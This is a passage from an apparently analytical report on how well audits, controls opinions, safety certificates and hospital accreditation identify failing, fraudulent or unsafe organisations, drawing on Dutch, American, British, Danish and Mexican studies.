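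ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, responded that audit quality had improved since the construction company Carillion collapsed in 2018. Its chief executive, Alan Vallance, cited inspections in which the Financial Reporting Council, the British audit regulator, had rated a growing share of audits as good. ICAEW also complained that the Lab had said too little about the company directors responsible for the failures and about the government's decision to halt reform.

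Audits may have improved. The Lab's headline figure pools 13 years, most of them before or around Carillion's collapse, so it could hide better performance at the end. But testing this would require counting warnings before and after 2018, among both the companies that collapsed and those that survived, rather than relying on inspectors' ratings of audits. The point about directors' responsibility may well be fair, but investors who relied on a clean verdict lost the same amount of money whoever was to blame.

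Audit Reform Lab and ICAEW both wanted Parliament to replace the Financial Reporting Council with a stronger body, the Audit, Reporting and Governance Authority. Audit Reform Lab also wanted the law to separate auditing from consulting and to end audit partners' limited liability. ICAEW regretted that the government had dropped a planned yearly Resilience Statement, in which a company would have explained how it was managing risks over the short, medium and long term. The government withdrew that plan in late 2023, after companies objected to the extra reporting, and abandoned audit reform in January 2026.

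A Resilience Statement might have helped with the problem of yes-or-no verdicts, since directors would have had to describe risks that fall short of substantial doubt. But the company itself would have written it, and companies near collapse have strong reasons to sound confident.

### Failing companies that publish nothing

Dutch data are more nearly complete than the American table. In *Accountability under pressure*, Bosman identified 572 bankruptcies from 2012 to 2020 among organisations that Dutch law required to have an audit. Most were private companies. Separately, the Dutch regulator, the AFM, asks audit firms each year how many warnings they have given. Of the 142,817 audit opinions whose type was known, 4,979 contained a warning.

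Only 62 of the 572 bankrupt organisations had published an audit opinion on their final year, and 39 of those opinions contained no warning. Bosman reports two miss rates from these 39 cases. Dividing them by the 62 published opinions gives 63%, which is the miss rate in the usual sense. Dividing them by the 137,838 clean opinions in the whole market gives 0.03%, which is the chance that an organisation with a clean opinion goes bankrupt. This second rate would be tiny even if auditors were guessing, because bankruptcies made up only 0.31% of all audits.

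The false-alarm rate looks very high. Auditors gave 2,716 warnings from 2012 to 2018, and bankruptcy followed within 12 months of the date of the accounts in only 20 cases, so more than 99% were false alarms by that measure. Another 103 bankruptcies followed in the second year and 90 in the third, which still leaves 92% of warnings without a bankruptcy after 36 months.

The 12-month figure is a harsh measure of the auditors because the 12 months start on the date of the accounts. The bankrupt organisations that did publish accounts took an average of 295 days to publish them, which leaves only about 70 days for the warning to come true. In the American research, a full year ran from the audit report. Bankruptcy is also so rare in the Dutch market that about 97% of warnings would be followed by no bankruptcy even if the auditors matched the American likelihood ratio of 8.7.

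Combining the two sources gives a rough likelihood ratio of 10 to 11 for Dutch warnings, since auditors warned about 23 of the 62 bankrupt organisations with a published opinion (37%) and about 3.5% of all the others. A warning in the Netherlands seems to be at least as informative as one in the United States, despite a false-alarm rate that might suggest otherwise. A clean opinion is less informative, with a ratio of about 0.65.

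These estimates are shaky because 510 of the 572 organisations published no opinion on their final year. Some of their auditors had serious doubts that outsiders never saw. Deloitte privately warned the managers of the fashion company Mexx in June 2014 that its survival was at risk. Mexx went bankrupt the following March, having published only unaudited accounts for 2013. Partner Logistics, a storage company, disclosed in draft accounts published in January 2012 that its auditor was still considering what to say about its future, and it was bankrupt by June.

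If the auditors of all 510 had been about to warn, auditors would have recognised 533 of the 572 failures, or 93%. If none had, the figure would be 4%. The true figure could be anywhere between these, and the 37% from the published opinions may well be too low, since a company that expects a warning has a motive to delay its accounts. The lower bound is the one that matters to someone outside the company, because only 23 of the 572 organisations had a public warning in the opinion on their final year.

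The conclusion about false alarms is much safer. If an auditor reported a warning to the AFM but the client never published it, Bosman's method would count the warning as a false alarm even if the client went bankrupt. But even if this had happened with all 510, 89% of the 4,979 warnings would still not have been followed by a prompt bankruptcy.

Bosman describes missing accounts as themselves a red flag, and recommends copying Germany, which fines late filers automatically. The most striking figure in support is that 81% of the bankrupt organisations filed nothing for their final year. However, much of this could be due to timing, because Dutch organisations have 12 months to file. If bankruptcies were spread evenly over the year after the date of the accounts, and every organisation filed on day 300, about 82% would go bankrupt before filing.

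The figures for earlier years are better evidence, since those deadlines had passed. Three years before bankruptcy, 4% of the organisations filed nothing, and two years before, 10% did. Over the same period, the share whose filings were late, incomplete or missing rose from 36% to 44%. We would expect these increases if trouble leads companies to disclose less. But we cannot calculate how strong a warning missed deadlines are without knowing how many healthy organisations also miss them. German-style fines would probably make the warning stronger, because sound companies would then nearly always file on time.

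All these rates count each company once, whatever its size, so an auditor who catches many small failures but misses a few huge ones can have a respectable sensitivity and still be of little use to creditors as a whole. The 25 largest Dutch bankruptcies accounted for €11.4 billion of the €15.7 billion in creditors' claims that Bosman estimates for the whole sample. Eight of the 25 had a warning in their last adopted accounts, some of which were up to three years old, and those eight accounted for 19% of the €11.4 billion. None of the three largest had a warning. Royal Imtech, an engineering group with 22,000 employees, filed accounts without a warning in May 2015 and went bankrupt in August.

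### Can a warning cause the collapse?

Some of the companies that collapsed after an auditor's warning might have survived without it. If so, the American table overstates how well auditors identify unsound companies.

No one has run a randomised trial of auditors' warnings, and Papakostas and colleagues explain why the usual alternatives don't work. Comparing companies with similar accounts fails because the auditor may have warned about one of them based on confidential information. Comparing strict auditors with lenient ones also fails, because companies choose their auditors.

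Their solution is to assume different amounts of private knowledge and see how the answer changes. In their model, each company has a hidden quantity *u*, which stands for what the auditor knows and the researchers don't. A high *u* makes both a warning and a bankruptcy more likely:

chance of a warning = Φ(*g* + *u*)

chance of bankruptcy with a warning = Φ(*b*₁ + *u*)

chance of bankruptcy without a warning = Φ(*b*₀ + *u*)

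Here *g*, *b*₁ and *b*₀ are scores that a machine-learning model estimates from the company's public data, and Φ is the standard function for turning such a score into a probability. The gap between *b*₁ and *b*₀ represents the harm that the warning itself does. The researchers can't tell from the data how widely *u* varies between companies, so they try several values for its spread, σ. A σ of 1 means that the auditor's private knowledge matters as much as luck, while a σ of 0.1 means that the auditor knows almost nothing beyond what is public.

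The second column of the table gives their estimates of how much, on average, a warning raises a company's risk of bankruptcy. The other two columns are rough calculations that apply this average to the 1,535 companies with warnings. They show how many of the 282 correctly flagged bankruptcies the warnings would have caused, and what the likelihood ratio would be if the companies bankrupted by the warnings had survived.

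| Spread of private knowledge (σ) | Added risk from a warning | Bankruptcies caused, out of 282 | Likelihood ratio without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 percentage points | 154 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 4.1 percentage points | 63 | 7.4 |
| 1 | 0.7 percentage points | 11 | 8.5 |

The effect may be larger for companies already in trouble. In the group where it was largest, with σ at 0.5, a warning raised the risk from about 7% to 19%. But even if every warning had raised the risk that much, the likelihood ratio would be about 4. Self-fulfilling warnings could explain part of the auditors' success but hardly all of it.

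Papakostas and colleagues conclude that warnings probably do cause some bankruptcies. Their evidence is weaker than it looks, because their model assumes that a warning never makes bankruptcy less likely. This excludes cases where a warning frightens directors into cutting costs or finding new capital, so the estimate could only show harm. The study can show how large the harm might be, but the range is wide. When the researchers assumed that auditors' private knowledge varied widely and was mostly bad news, the added risk of bankruptcy fell to 0.3 percentage points.

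The disputes about how much harm warnings do and how much they add to public data therefore both depend on how much auditors know that isn't public, which is unknown. The less private information auditors have, the more damage their warnings do and the less outsiders learn from them that they couldn't have found elsewhere. Critics who hold both that auditors are poorly informed and that their warnings are harmless will find it hard to reconcile those views with these data.

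Bosman thinks fears about self-fulfilling warnings are overstated, because so few Dutch organisations go bankrupt after receiving one. In the published figures, bankruptcy followed 213 of the 2,716 warnings within three years, so at most about 8% of warnings can have caused a bankruptcy in that time. This is reassuring for auditors who fear that a warning would destroy a client, but it doesn't show whether the 213 organisations would have survived without one.

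## Do auditors find fraud, misstatement and weak controls?

Fraud is harder for auditors to detect than a risk of bankruptcy, because the managers who commit it try to deceive them. Auditors' accuracy is also harder to measure, because bankruptcies become public but a fraud may never be found. In the studies below, a company is unsound if it commits fraud, publishes accounts it later has to correct, or has weak financial controls.

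Researchers can find few objections in auditors' opinions on company accounts, because the SEC, the American securities regulator, does not normally accept accounts on which the auditor has reservations. A company whose auditor objects to a figure therefore tends to correct it before publication, and outsiders never hear of the dispute. Researchers have instead studied who exposed the frauds that became known, and have tested auditors' separate opinions on companies' internal controls.

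### Who exposes fraud

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examines 216 alleged frauds from 1996 to 2004 at American companies with more than $750 million in assets. All led to shareholder lawsuits, and the researchers excluded suits that courts dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million. They read about 800 news articles per case to find out who brought the alleged fraud to light.

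In 152 cases, someone other than the company's own board or managers exposed the fraud. Auditors exposed 16 of these frauds, or 10.5%. Employees exposed 17%, short-sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) 14.5%, and journalists and industry regulators 13% each. Few of these others had the auditors' access to the books. When the researchers gave more weight to frauds that led to larger fines and settlements, the auditors' share fell to 7%.

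This count slightly understates auditors' role, because it credits only whoever revealed the fraud first. The later study by Dyck and colleagues, which used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, also credits auditors who had qualified their opinion or resigned before the company or an analyst revealed the fraud. By that definition, auditors helped to expose at least 44 frauds. This second count is better for judging auditors' verdicts, since a qualified opinion is a warning even if someone else reveals the fraud. Still, auditors made no visible contribution to exposing roughly four-fifths of the known frauds. Neither count includes frauds that auditors stopped before the figures were published.

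Auditors may also have had reasons to keep quiet about fraud. Half of those who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with 14% to 15% of auditors whose clients' frauds came out some other way. Auditors exposed the fraud in only 16 cases, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The auditors' share of detections rose from 6% to 24% after the scandals at Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom and a new auditing standard on fraud in October 2002.

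### How much fraud stays hidden

The share of known frauds that auditors exposed excludes frauds that nobody exposed. Dyck and colleagues estimated how many frauds go undetected by using the unusual scrutiny that Arthur Andersen's former clients, about a fifth of large American companies, received after Andersen collapsed.

The researchers compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. They counted only misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. Because nobody had foreseen Andersen's collapse, the extra scrutiny of its former clients could not have deterred misconduct that was already under way. If misconduct was equally common in both groups, and the new scrutiny exposed all of it at the former Andersen clients, then the share of misconduct that normally comes to light is the share of other companies caught divided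 by the share of former Andersen clients caught. The counts below follow from the study's totals and ratios.

| Misconduct | Former Andersen clients caught | Other companies caught | Share normally detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud that an auditor exposed or flagged | 7 (2.0%) | 14 (0.6%) | 29% |
| Corrected accounts, excluding clerical errors | 51 (14.4%) | 117 (4.9%) | 34% |
| Alleged securities fraud of any kind | 15 (4.2%) | 48 (2.0%) | 47% |
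| SEC enforcement over accounting | 13 (3.7%) | 46 (1.9%) | 52% |

The best estimate, 33%, pools the first two rows because new auditors were most likely to uncover those kinds of misconduct. Its 95% confidence interval is 24% to 45%.

The true rates are probably somewhat lower, because the new scrutiny is unlikely to have exposed everything. In perhaps a quarter of cases, the old Andersen partner moved to another firm and took the client with them.

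The estimates would be too low, however, if Andersen's clients had already misbehaved more than other companies. From 1998 to 2000, 16.4% of Andersen's clients published accounts that they later corrected, compared with 13.7% of other companies. That gap could easily be chance, and on most other measures Andersen's clients were no worse than the rest or slightly better. The researchers also found no significant difference between the groups when they repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, after the special scrutiny had faded. If the 1998 to 2000 gap was real, the detection rate for false accounts would be about 40% instead of 34%.

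The estimate in the first row of the table is much less reliable than the one in the second. Four of the seven former Andersen clients behind the first estimate were in communications and transport, and without that sector it doubles to 59%. The second estimate, for corrected accounts, changes little, to 36%. So the evidence that most false accounting goes undetected is fairly strong, but it covers many misstatements less serious than fraud.

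In an average year, 3.4% of large companies were committing an alleged securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing by the pooled detection rate gives the study's main estimate, which includes undetected fraud, of about 10%. Using the 47% detection rate for securities fraud instead gives 7%. Nearly all of these companies would have had clean opinions on their accounts, so an investor should have expected seven to ten of every 100 companies with clean opinions to be engaged in such misconduct. Some of it is outside an auditor's remit, such as the auction house Sotheby's failing to tell shareholders that it was fixing prices. For severe misreporting that auditors can detect, the estimate is about 2.5%.

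### Audits of internal controls

Enron and WorldCom also led Congress to pass the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 404(a) requires the managers of every listed company to assess its internal controls over financial reporting, such as having a second person approve each payment. Section 404(b) requires an outside auditor to assess them too, though smaller companies are exempt. The auditor must flag any "material weakness", a fault that leaves a reasonable possibility of a significant error in the accounts. Auditors flag a fair number of these weaknesses, but they raise few flags in their opinions on the accounts.

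Auditors miss most of the companies that turn out to have a problem. *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (Rice and Weber, 2011) examines companies that had to correct their published accounts and later turned out to have had weak controls at the time. Only 32.4% had reported a weakness when they published the incorrect figures, and the share fell over time. Larger companies, companies that needed to raise capital, and clients of the biggest audit firms were less likely to report one. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, cites a similar finding by Radu and Zanella that auditors had flagged 34% of companies with unreliable accounts before the problem became public.

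Hindsight probably makes these results look worse than they are. Once a company has admitted that its accounts were wrong, it can hardly claim that its controls were working, and in 93 of 100 corrections that GAO examined, managers said they were not. A weakness that is obvious after the error has surfaced may have been hard to judge a year earlier. But the auditors' record still looks poor when companies that never admitted a weakness are left out. The American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404* describes a later study by Rice, Weber and Wu, in which 134 of 659 companies that corrected their accounts had reported weak controls beforehand. Another 314 admitted the weakness only afterward. The share that gave warning is 20% if all 659 had weak controls, and 30% if only those that admitted it did.

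To know what a flag is worth, we also need to know how often auditors flag companies that never get into trouble. American Accounting Association's *Much criticized though it has been, this financial rule* (2017) summarises a study by Donelson, Ege and McInnis of some 14,000 auditors' opinions on controls at large and mid-sized companies. They looked for frauds that came to light in the following three years. With the totals rounded, their results make this table:

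| | Fraud revealed | No fraud revealed | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakness flagged | 36 | 1,464 | 1,500 |
| Clean verdict | 91 | 12,409 | 12,500 |
| All | 127 | 13,873 | 14,000 |

Auditors flagged 28% of the frauds and about 11% of other companies, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2.7 for a flag and 0.8 for a clean opinion. The AUC is 0.59, compared with 0.74 for American going-concern warnings. These figures are approximate because a company gets a new opinion every year and one fraud can follow several opinions. The researchers themselves estimate that fraud was 80% to 90% more common at flagged companies than at companies in general. That is a smaller difference than in the raw numbers, presumably because they adjusted for other differences between companies.

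In three-quarters of the 36 flagged cases, the auditor noticed conditions that would allow fraud but missed the fraud already under way. Chief executives were named in 111 of the 127 cases, which helps explain why so many frauds occurred at companies with clean verdicts. Requiring two people to approve each payment does little to stop a chief executive who can order both of them to sign.

The likelihood ratio of 2.7, already modest, may be too high. Rice, Weber and Wu found that among companies that corrected their accounts, those that had reported weaknesses beforehand were more likely to face SEC action and shareholder lawsuits, probably because their managers could no longer claim ignorance. Donelson and his co-authors identified frauds from such cases, so they would have counted a larger share of the flagged frauds than of the unflagged ones. If a flagged fraud was one and a half times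 as likely to end in a lawsuit or prosecution, auditors flagged only about 21% of all frauds, and the likelihood ratio falls to about 2.

The likelihood ratio for corrected accounts depends heavily on the share of all companies that auditors flag. If they flag 20% to 32% of the companies that will have to correct their accounts and 11% of all companies, the ratio is between 2 and 3. Auditors have since come to flag a smaller share of companies. Audit Analytics' *SOX 404 Disclosures* reports that they found controls ineffective in only 5.8% of assessments for 2021, even after an increase. If they still flag the same share of companies that will have to correct their accounts, the ratio is now between 4 and 6, but that share may have changed too.

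GAO cites conflicting research on whether flags predict corrections. A 2019 study found a link, while a report from the Center for Audit Quality, which represents the audit profession, found that flags did not predict them. Both findings could be correct for the data used. An auditor often finds a weakness by finding an error in this year's figures. If the company fixes the error before publication, there is nothing to correct later, and a justified flag counts as a false alarm.

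### Companies with and without a controls audit

The exemptions for smaller companies let researchers compare reports on controls that an auditor has checked with those written by managers alone. Kinney and Shepardson (2011), in *Do Control Effectiveness Disclosures Require SOX 404(b) Internal Control Audits?*, found that small companies disclosed substantially more weaknesses when their controls were first audited.

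*Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) estimates that, among exempt companies whose managers declared their controls effective, about 9.3% probably had ineffective ones. It calculates that an audit would cut this to 5.8%, removing more than a third of the false clean reports. The exemption saved companies $388 million in audit fees from 2007 to 2014, but the paper also estimates $719 million in lost performance, because companies left faults unrepaired, and $935 million in delayed share-price falls. The last figure bears on what audit verdicts reveal because it reflects how investors kept overpaying for companies with hidden weaknesses.

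Other comparisons find no benefit from the audits. From 2014 to 2016, an average of 2.5% of small exempt companies a year made significant corrections to their accounts, compared with 2.7% of the mid-sized companies that needed a controls audit, according to SEC figures reproduced by GAO. *Is SOX 404(A) management internal control reporting an effective alternative* found that misstatements fell more at small companies whose managers had just become required to report on internal controls than at slightly larger companies. In 2020 the SEC exempted more companies with low revenue. *Financial Reporting Consequences of Exempting Low-Revenue Issuers from the Internal Control Audit*, by McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues, found no rise in weaknesses or misstatements at these companies relative to those just above the revenue limit.

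These results are limited evidence against controls audits. They mainly test whether an audit improves a company's accounts, and an audit that doesn't could still tell investors something true about the company. Exempt companies also still have their accounts audited, so the comparisons are between companies with one audit and companies with two. And if fewer people are looking for weaknesses, the number reported could stay steady even as controls get worse.

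### What inspectors find in auditors' files

Regulators also inspect the auditors. Inspectors from the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, read the files from some of each audit firm's work, with an emphasis on risky audits. They found that the auditor had signed an opinion without enough evidence to support it in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. At the four biggest firms, the rate fell from 26% to 20%. Britain's Financial Reporting Council judged in 2022–23 that 77% of the audits it inspected at the largest firms were good or needed only limited improvement, up from 71% two years before.

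An audit file can be deficient even when the auditor's opinion is right. Suppose an auditor should ask 50 of a company's customers to confirm what they owe, but asks only five. The other 45 debts may all be genuine, but the auditor would have signed the same opinion if they had been invented, so a clean opinion is much weaker evidence on this point than its readers assume. It also doesn't follow that 39% of all American audits are deficient, because inspectors don't choose audits at random.

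Inspections are more useful for interpreting a change in the number of weaknesses auditors report. Around 2009, that number was falling. Controls may have been improving, but according to *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, the SEC suspected that auditors were overlooking weaknesses, and the PCAOB told its inspectors to check whether auditors had enough evidence for their opinions. Schroeder and Shepardson (2016), in *Do SOX 404 Control Audits and Management Assessments Improve Overall Internal Control*, cite the PCAOB's 2013 disclosure that 15% of the controls audits it had inspected were ineffective. That made the suspicion more credible, though an inspector who finds too little evidence in an audit file still doesn't know whether the client's controls were weak.

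### Silicon Valley Bank and Wirecard

KPMG gave clean opinions on the accounts of the three American banks that failed in 2023. It missed their coming collapse, but the accounts contained no known falsehoods. KPMG had also found Silicon Valley Bank's internal controls effective, but that finding covered only controls over financial reporting, such as those meant to ensure that the bank recorded its bonds under the right rules. The bank's risk managers were responsible for judging whether it was wise to hold so many long-term bonds when depositors could leave overnight, and the Federal Reserve later severely criticised their failings.

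Wirecard, a German payments company, reported false figures. It claimed to have €1.9 billion in accounts managed by trustees in Asia, and its auditor, EY, had given it clean opinions for about a decade. The Financial Times had been publishing doubts about the company for years. In June 2020 the newspaper reported that EY had relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee when auditing the 2016 to 2018 accounts, and had not checked with the Singapore bank that supposedly held much of the money. When EY sought confirmation for the 2019 accounts, two banks in the Philippines replied that the documents showing Wirecard's deposits were fake. EY refused to sign off on the accounts, and Wirecard filed for insolvency on 25 June.

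EY was, as it said, the victim of an elaborate fraud, but the fraud depended on EY accepting papers that came through the people it was auditing. Germany's audit regulator concluded in 2023 that EY had breached its duties, fined it €500,000 and barred it from taking on new audits of listed companies for two years. KPMG, which Wirecard's board had hired in 2019 to investigate the press allegations, reported in April 2020 that it could not verify that the money existed. Asking the bank in Singapore directly about the money might well have exposed Wirecard years earlier. The same check would have made no difference at Silicon Valley Bank, because its bonds existed.

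## Do safety, health and labour certificates identify the safer workplaces?

Harm is a matter of degree, unlike bankruptcy. Every large factory has some injuries and every hospital has some deaths, so researchers who study safety certificates mostly compare how much harm occurs at organisations with and without one. In this section, an unsound organisation is one that causes more injury, illness or pollution than comparable organisations. Some of the schemes are compulsory, some are voluntary, and some are voluntary in law but hard to refuse because buyers demand them.

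### Safer workplaces seek certificates

OHSAS 18001, since replaced by ISO 45001, was an international standard for managing health and safety at work. It required a workplace to have certain procedures, such as one for investigating accidents, but set no limit on the number of injuries. Certification was voluntary, though some buyers looked for it in their suppliers.

*Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) matched certification records from 1995 to 2016 with injury figures that American employers report to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Ten certification bodies supplied records of just over 1,300 certifications, according to *Organisational benefits of having a certified occupational health and safety management system*, a podcast about the data. According to BSI, a certification body, the analysis covered only about 300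 certified workplaces, presumably because the Bureau surveys a sample of employers.

The study found that certified workplaces were safer, partly because workplaces with fewer injuries were more likely to seek certification. Certification also reduced injuries and illnesses by 20%, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted duties by 24%.

To separate the two effects, the researchers matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how each group changed over time. The invented figures below, for injuries per 1,000 workers a year, show how this works.

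| | Before certification | After certification |
|---|---|---|
| Certified workplaces | 40 | 24 |
| Uncertified workplaces that were equally safe at the start | 40 | 30 |
| All uncertified workplaces | 60 | 45 |

Injuries fell by 16 at certified workplaces, but they also fell by 10 at equally safe workplaces without a certificate. Certification therefore accounts for only 6 of the 16, a 20% reduction from the 30 injuries that would otherwise have occurred. Afterwards, certified workplaces had 21 fewer injuries than uncertified ones in general, 6 because of certification and 15 because safer workplaces had applied for it.

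A buyer choosing a supplier can use the whole gap of 21, whatever its cause, but a government that made the certificate compulsory could not count on the 15 due to selection, because unsafe workplaces would have to apply too. In practice, selection seems to have been strong. *Harvard study shows health and safety management systems make safer workplace*, a summary of the research by the certifier Bureau Veritas, reports that each additional injury case lowered a workplace's chance of adopting a certified system by 21%.

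The estimate of 20% is less secure than the finding that certified workplaces are safer. Matching controls only for differences that the researchers can measure. If a factory hires a better safety manager, who reduces injuries and also applies for a certificate, the manager's effect will be wrongly attributed to the certificate. Smaller studies have had mixed results. Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, found that safety improved after certification at 211 listed American manufacturers, while *A study of the effect of OHSAS 18001* found an improvement at only one of three certified companies in Iran.

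An average difference of 20% also leaves a buyer quite uncertain about any one supplier. Suppose that certified workplaces average four injuries a year and uncertified ones five, and that the yearly numbers vary around those averages only by chance. If we pair a certified workplace with an uncertified one at random, the certified one will have fewer injuries that year in about 63% of pairs, counting ties as half.

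### A badge that nobody checked

Responsible Care, an American chemical industry programme, attracted the dirtier firms. The Chemical Manufacturers Association created it in 1989, after disasters such as the one at Bhopal in India had reduced public trust in the industry. Joining the association was voluntary, but members had to adopt the programme, which included six codes with more than 100 management practices. Members assessed their own progress, no outsider had to verify it, and the association expelled nobody for falling short.

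King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* studied 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. It weighted each plant's reported emissions by toxicity and compared the total with the amount expected for a plant of its size in its branch of the industry. In 1990, firms with higher emissions than expected were more likely to be members of Responsible Care, the industry's self-regulation programme. Members then improved no faster than other firms, and in some statistical models more slowly.

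Dirtier firms had more to gain from the programme's reputation, and nothing stopped them from joining. King and Lenox acknowledge that members may instead have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier than they were. Either way, an outsider in the 1990s had no reason to treat membership as evidence of a clean plant.

The industry began to introduce outside certification only in 2002. King and Lenox had hoped it would help distinguish clean firms from dirty ones, but their data end too early to test this. The contrast with OHSAS 18001, which did have outside certifiers, is weak evidence that checking keeps poor performers out, because the two schemes also differ in industry and in the harm researchers measured.

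### Danish hospitals had no choice

Denmark provides a better test of how informative auditors' verdicts are, because every public hospital there had to go through accreditation. Differences between hospitals with good and bad verdicts therefore can't be due to which hospitals volunteered.

The programme started in 2009. Teams of health professionals visited each hospital and judged whether it met a long list of standards, many of them about procedures. Falstie-Jensen's *Hospital accreditation* covers the first round at 31 hospitals. At first, 11 received full accreditation and 20 only partial. The 20 then had to submit more documents or accept a second visit. After that, all 31 were accredited, so the final certificate could not help patients choose among them.

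The initial verdicts were more informative. Among 276,980 patients, 4.14% of those at fully accredited hospitals died within 30 days of admission, compared with 4.28% at partially accredited ones. After Falstie-Jensen adjusted for differences between patients, such as age, diagnosis and other illnesses, the odds of death were 17% lower at the fully accredited hospitals (95% confidence interval 4% to 28%). That is about seven fewer deaths per 1,000 patients.

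Most of this difference comes from the statistical adjustment, since the raw gap is only about 1.4 deaths per 1,000. Some adjustment is necessary, because a hospital that takes sicker patients will have more deaths even if its care is excellent. But if the adjustment was wrong, the result could be much too large or too small. Falstie-Jensen had worked for the institute that ran the accreditation programme and helped to fund the research, but the data on deaths came from national registers that the institute didn't control.

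Later data support the finding. Falstie-Jensen, Bogh and Johnsen (2018), in *Consecutive cycles of hospital accreditation*, looked at patients from 2012 to 2015. The odds of death were 12% higher at hospitals that received only partial accreditation in the second round. The odds were 26% higher at hospitals that did poorly in both rounds than at hospitals that did well in both. We would expect this if each verdict is partly informative and partly luck. However, emergency readmissions were no more common at the hospitals that did poorly in both rounds.

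Patients would have learned more from stricter verdicts. Falstie-Jensen applied the programme's 2012 rating rules to the first-round results and found that two hospitals would have failed. Compared with patients at partially accredited hospitals, patients at these two had about half the odds of receiving the recommended care and 18% higher odds of dying.

As with going-concern warnings, the details behind the verdict may be more useful than the verdict. At hospitals that met a standard for monitoring patients and responding to alarming readings, the odds of death were 33% lower overall and 51% lower for patients admitted with acute critical conditions. A similar-sounding standard, on reacting promptly to test results, made no clear difference. Only three hospitals failed each standard, so one unusual hospital could strongly affect the figures.

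In the mid-1990s, according to research by Chen and colleagues cited by Falstie-Jensen, the largest American hospital accreditor, now called the Joint Commission, gave 84% of hospitals the same grade, so the grades did little to distinguish them. Griffith and colleagues found a correlation of −0.085 between the accreditor's numerical scores for 742 hospitals and their death rates. Higher-scoring hospitals had slightly lower death rates on average, but the scores accounted for less than 1% of the variation in those rates.

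### Accredited or inspected by the state

An American hospital that wants payment from Medicare, the government's health insurance for older people, has to either pay a private accreditor to examine it or have a state agency inspect it. In practice, most hospitals have to undergo one of these examinations, but they can choose which.

Lam, Figueroa and colleagues (2018), in *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals*, compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that states had inspected. They used 4.2 million Medicare admissions and adjusted for differences between patients and between hospitals.

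| | Accredited | State-inspected |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, medical patients | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, surgical patients | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical patients | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgical patients | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Lam and colleagues' conclusion that accreditation is not associated with lower mortality is a little too strong. They set a strict threshold because they were making several comparisons, and the gap among medical patients missed it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points. Four fewer deaths per 1,000 patients would matter, if the difference is real. But hospitals with more money are probably more likely to pay for accreditation, which should have made accredited hospitals look better than the examination alone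 would.

The study shows that a patient learns little from knowing which kind of examiner a hospital chose. It does not show that audits of hospitals reveal nothing, because it included no unexamined hospitals. The choice between accreditors also seems to matter little. *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* (2026) compared clients of the Joint Commission with those of a competitor, DNV, on 24 measures and found a significant difference on one, which is about what chance alone should produce in that many comparisons.

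Pellegrini (2019), in *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus*, objected that researchers should measure the outcomes that accreditation is designed to improve. The objection is reasonable for judging whether accreditors do their job, but patients who choose an accredited hospital because they think they are more likely to survive there need to know whether that is true.

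*The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a systematic review, is more favourable to accreditation. Among the studies it covers on patients' clinical outcomes, 15 found a benefit, five found no benefit and none found overall harm. The evidence on deaths is weaker than this count suggests, because all the studies that found lower mortality concerned either the Joint Commission or the Danish programme.

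Simple comparisons of hospital death rates can be misleading, as they are in Mexico. *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* covers 962 public hospitals, 542 of which were accredited by 2017. It concluded that accreditation had not improved quality, although the death rate at those hospitals fell by an eighth afterwards. Even after the fall, their death rate was 31% higher than at the unaccredited hospitals, perhaps because they treated more serious cases.

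### How many bad hospitals do accreditors miss?

None of these comparisons shows how often an accreditor passes a hospital that it should have failed, because that requires a second inspection of the same hospital. For years, the US government has had state inspectors visit a sample of the hospitals that private accreditors have approved. GAO found that, before 2004, the Joint Commission had failed to identify most of the hospitals where state inspectors then found violations of Medicare's requirements.

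The official measure of these misses makes them look much rarer than they are. The regulations of CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, explain it with an example. State inspectors revisit 200 facilities and find serious deficiencies at 60. The accreditor had found comparable deficiencies at only 22 of the 60. The "rate of disparity" is:

(60 − 22) ÷ 200 = 19%

But the accreditor missed 38 of the 60 deficient facilities, or 63%. The official rate of disparity is lower because it divides the misses by all 200 facilities, including the 140 without serious deficiencies. If only six of the 200 were deficient, the same miss rate would give a rate of disparity of about 2%. The measure also leaves out false alarms.

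State inspectors can also make mistakes, and a hospital can get worse between visits. Hospitals also behave differently while inspectors are present. Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017), in *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals*, compared admissions during the Joint Commission's inspections with admissions in the three weeks before and after. At 1,984 hospitals, 7.03% of patients admitted during inspection weeks died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% in the surrounding weeks. The adjusted difference was 0.12 percentage points, and it was larger at major teaching hospitals. The inspections were unannounced, so hospitals had no time to prepare, but inspectors saw somewhat better care than patients usually receive.

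A rule that CMS issued in June 2026 phases out the government's repeat inspections, and state officials will instead observe accreditors on their visits, according to the American Hospital Association. The rule takes effect on 16 June 2027, GAO reports. CMS (2026) says that the rule will reduce the burden on hospitals and make inspections more consistent. The rule also requires accreditors to use Medicare's own standards and gives their inspectors the same basic training as state inspectors. According to Slater (2026), in *CMS Finalizes Accrediting Organization Standards*, one of the concerns behind the rule was that some accreditors had warned hospitals of visits in advance.

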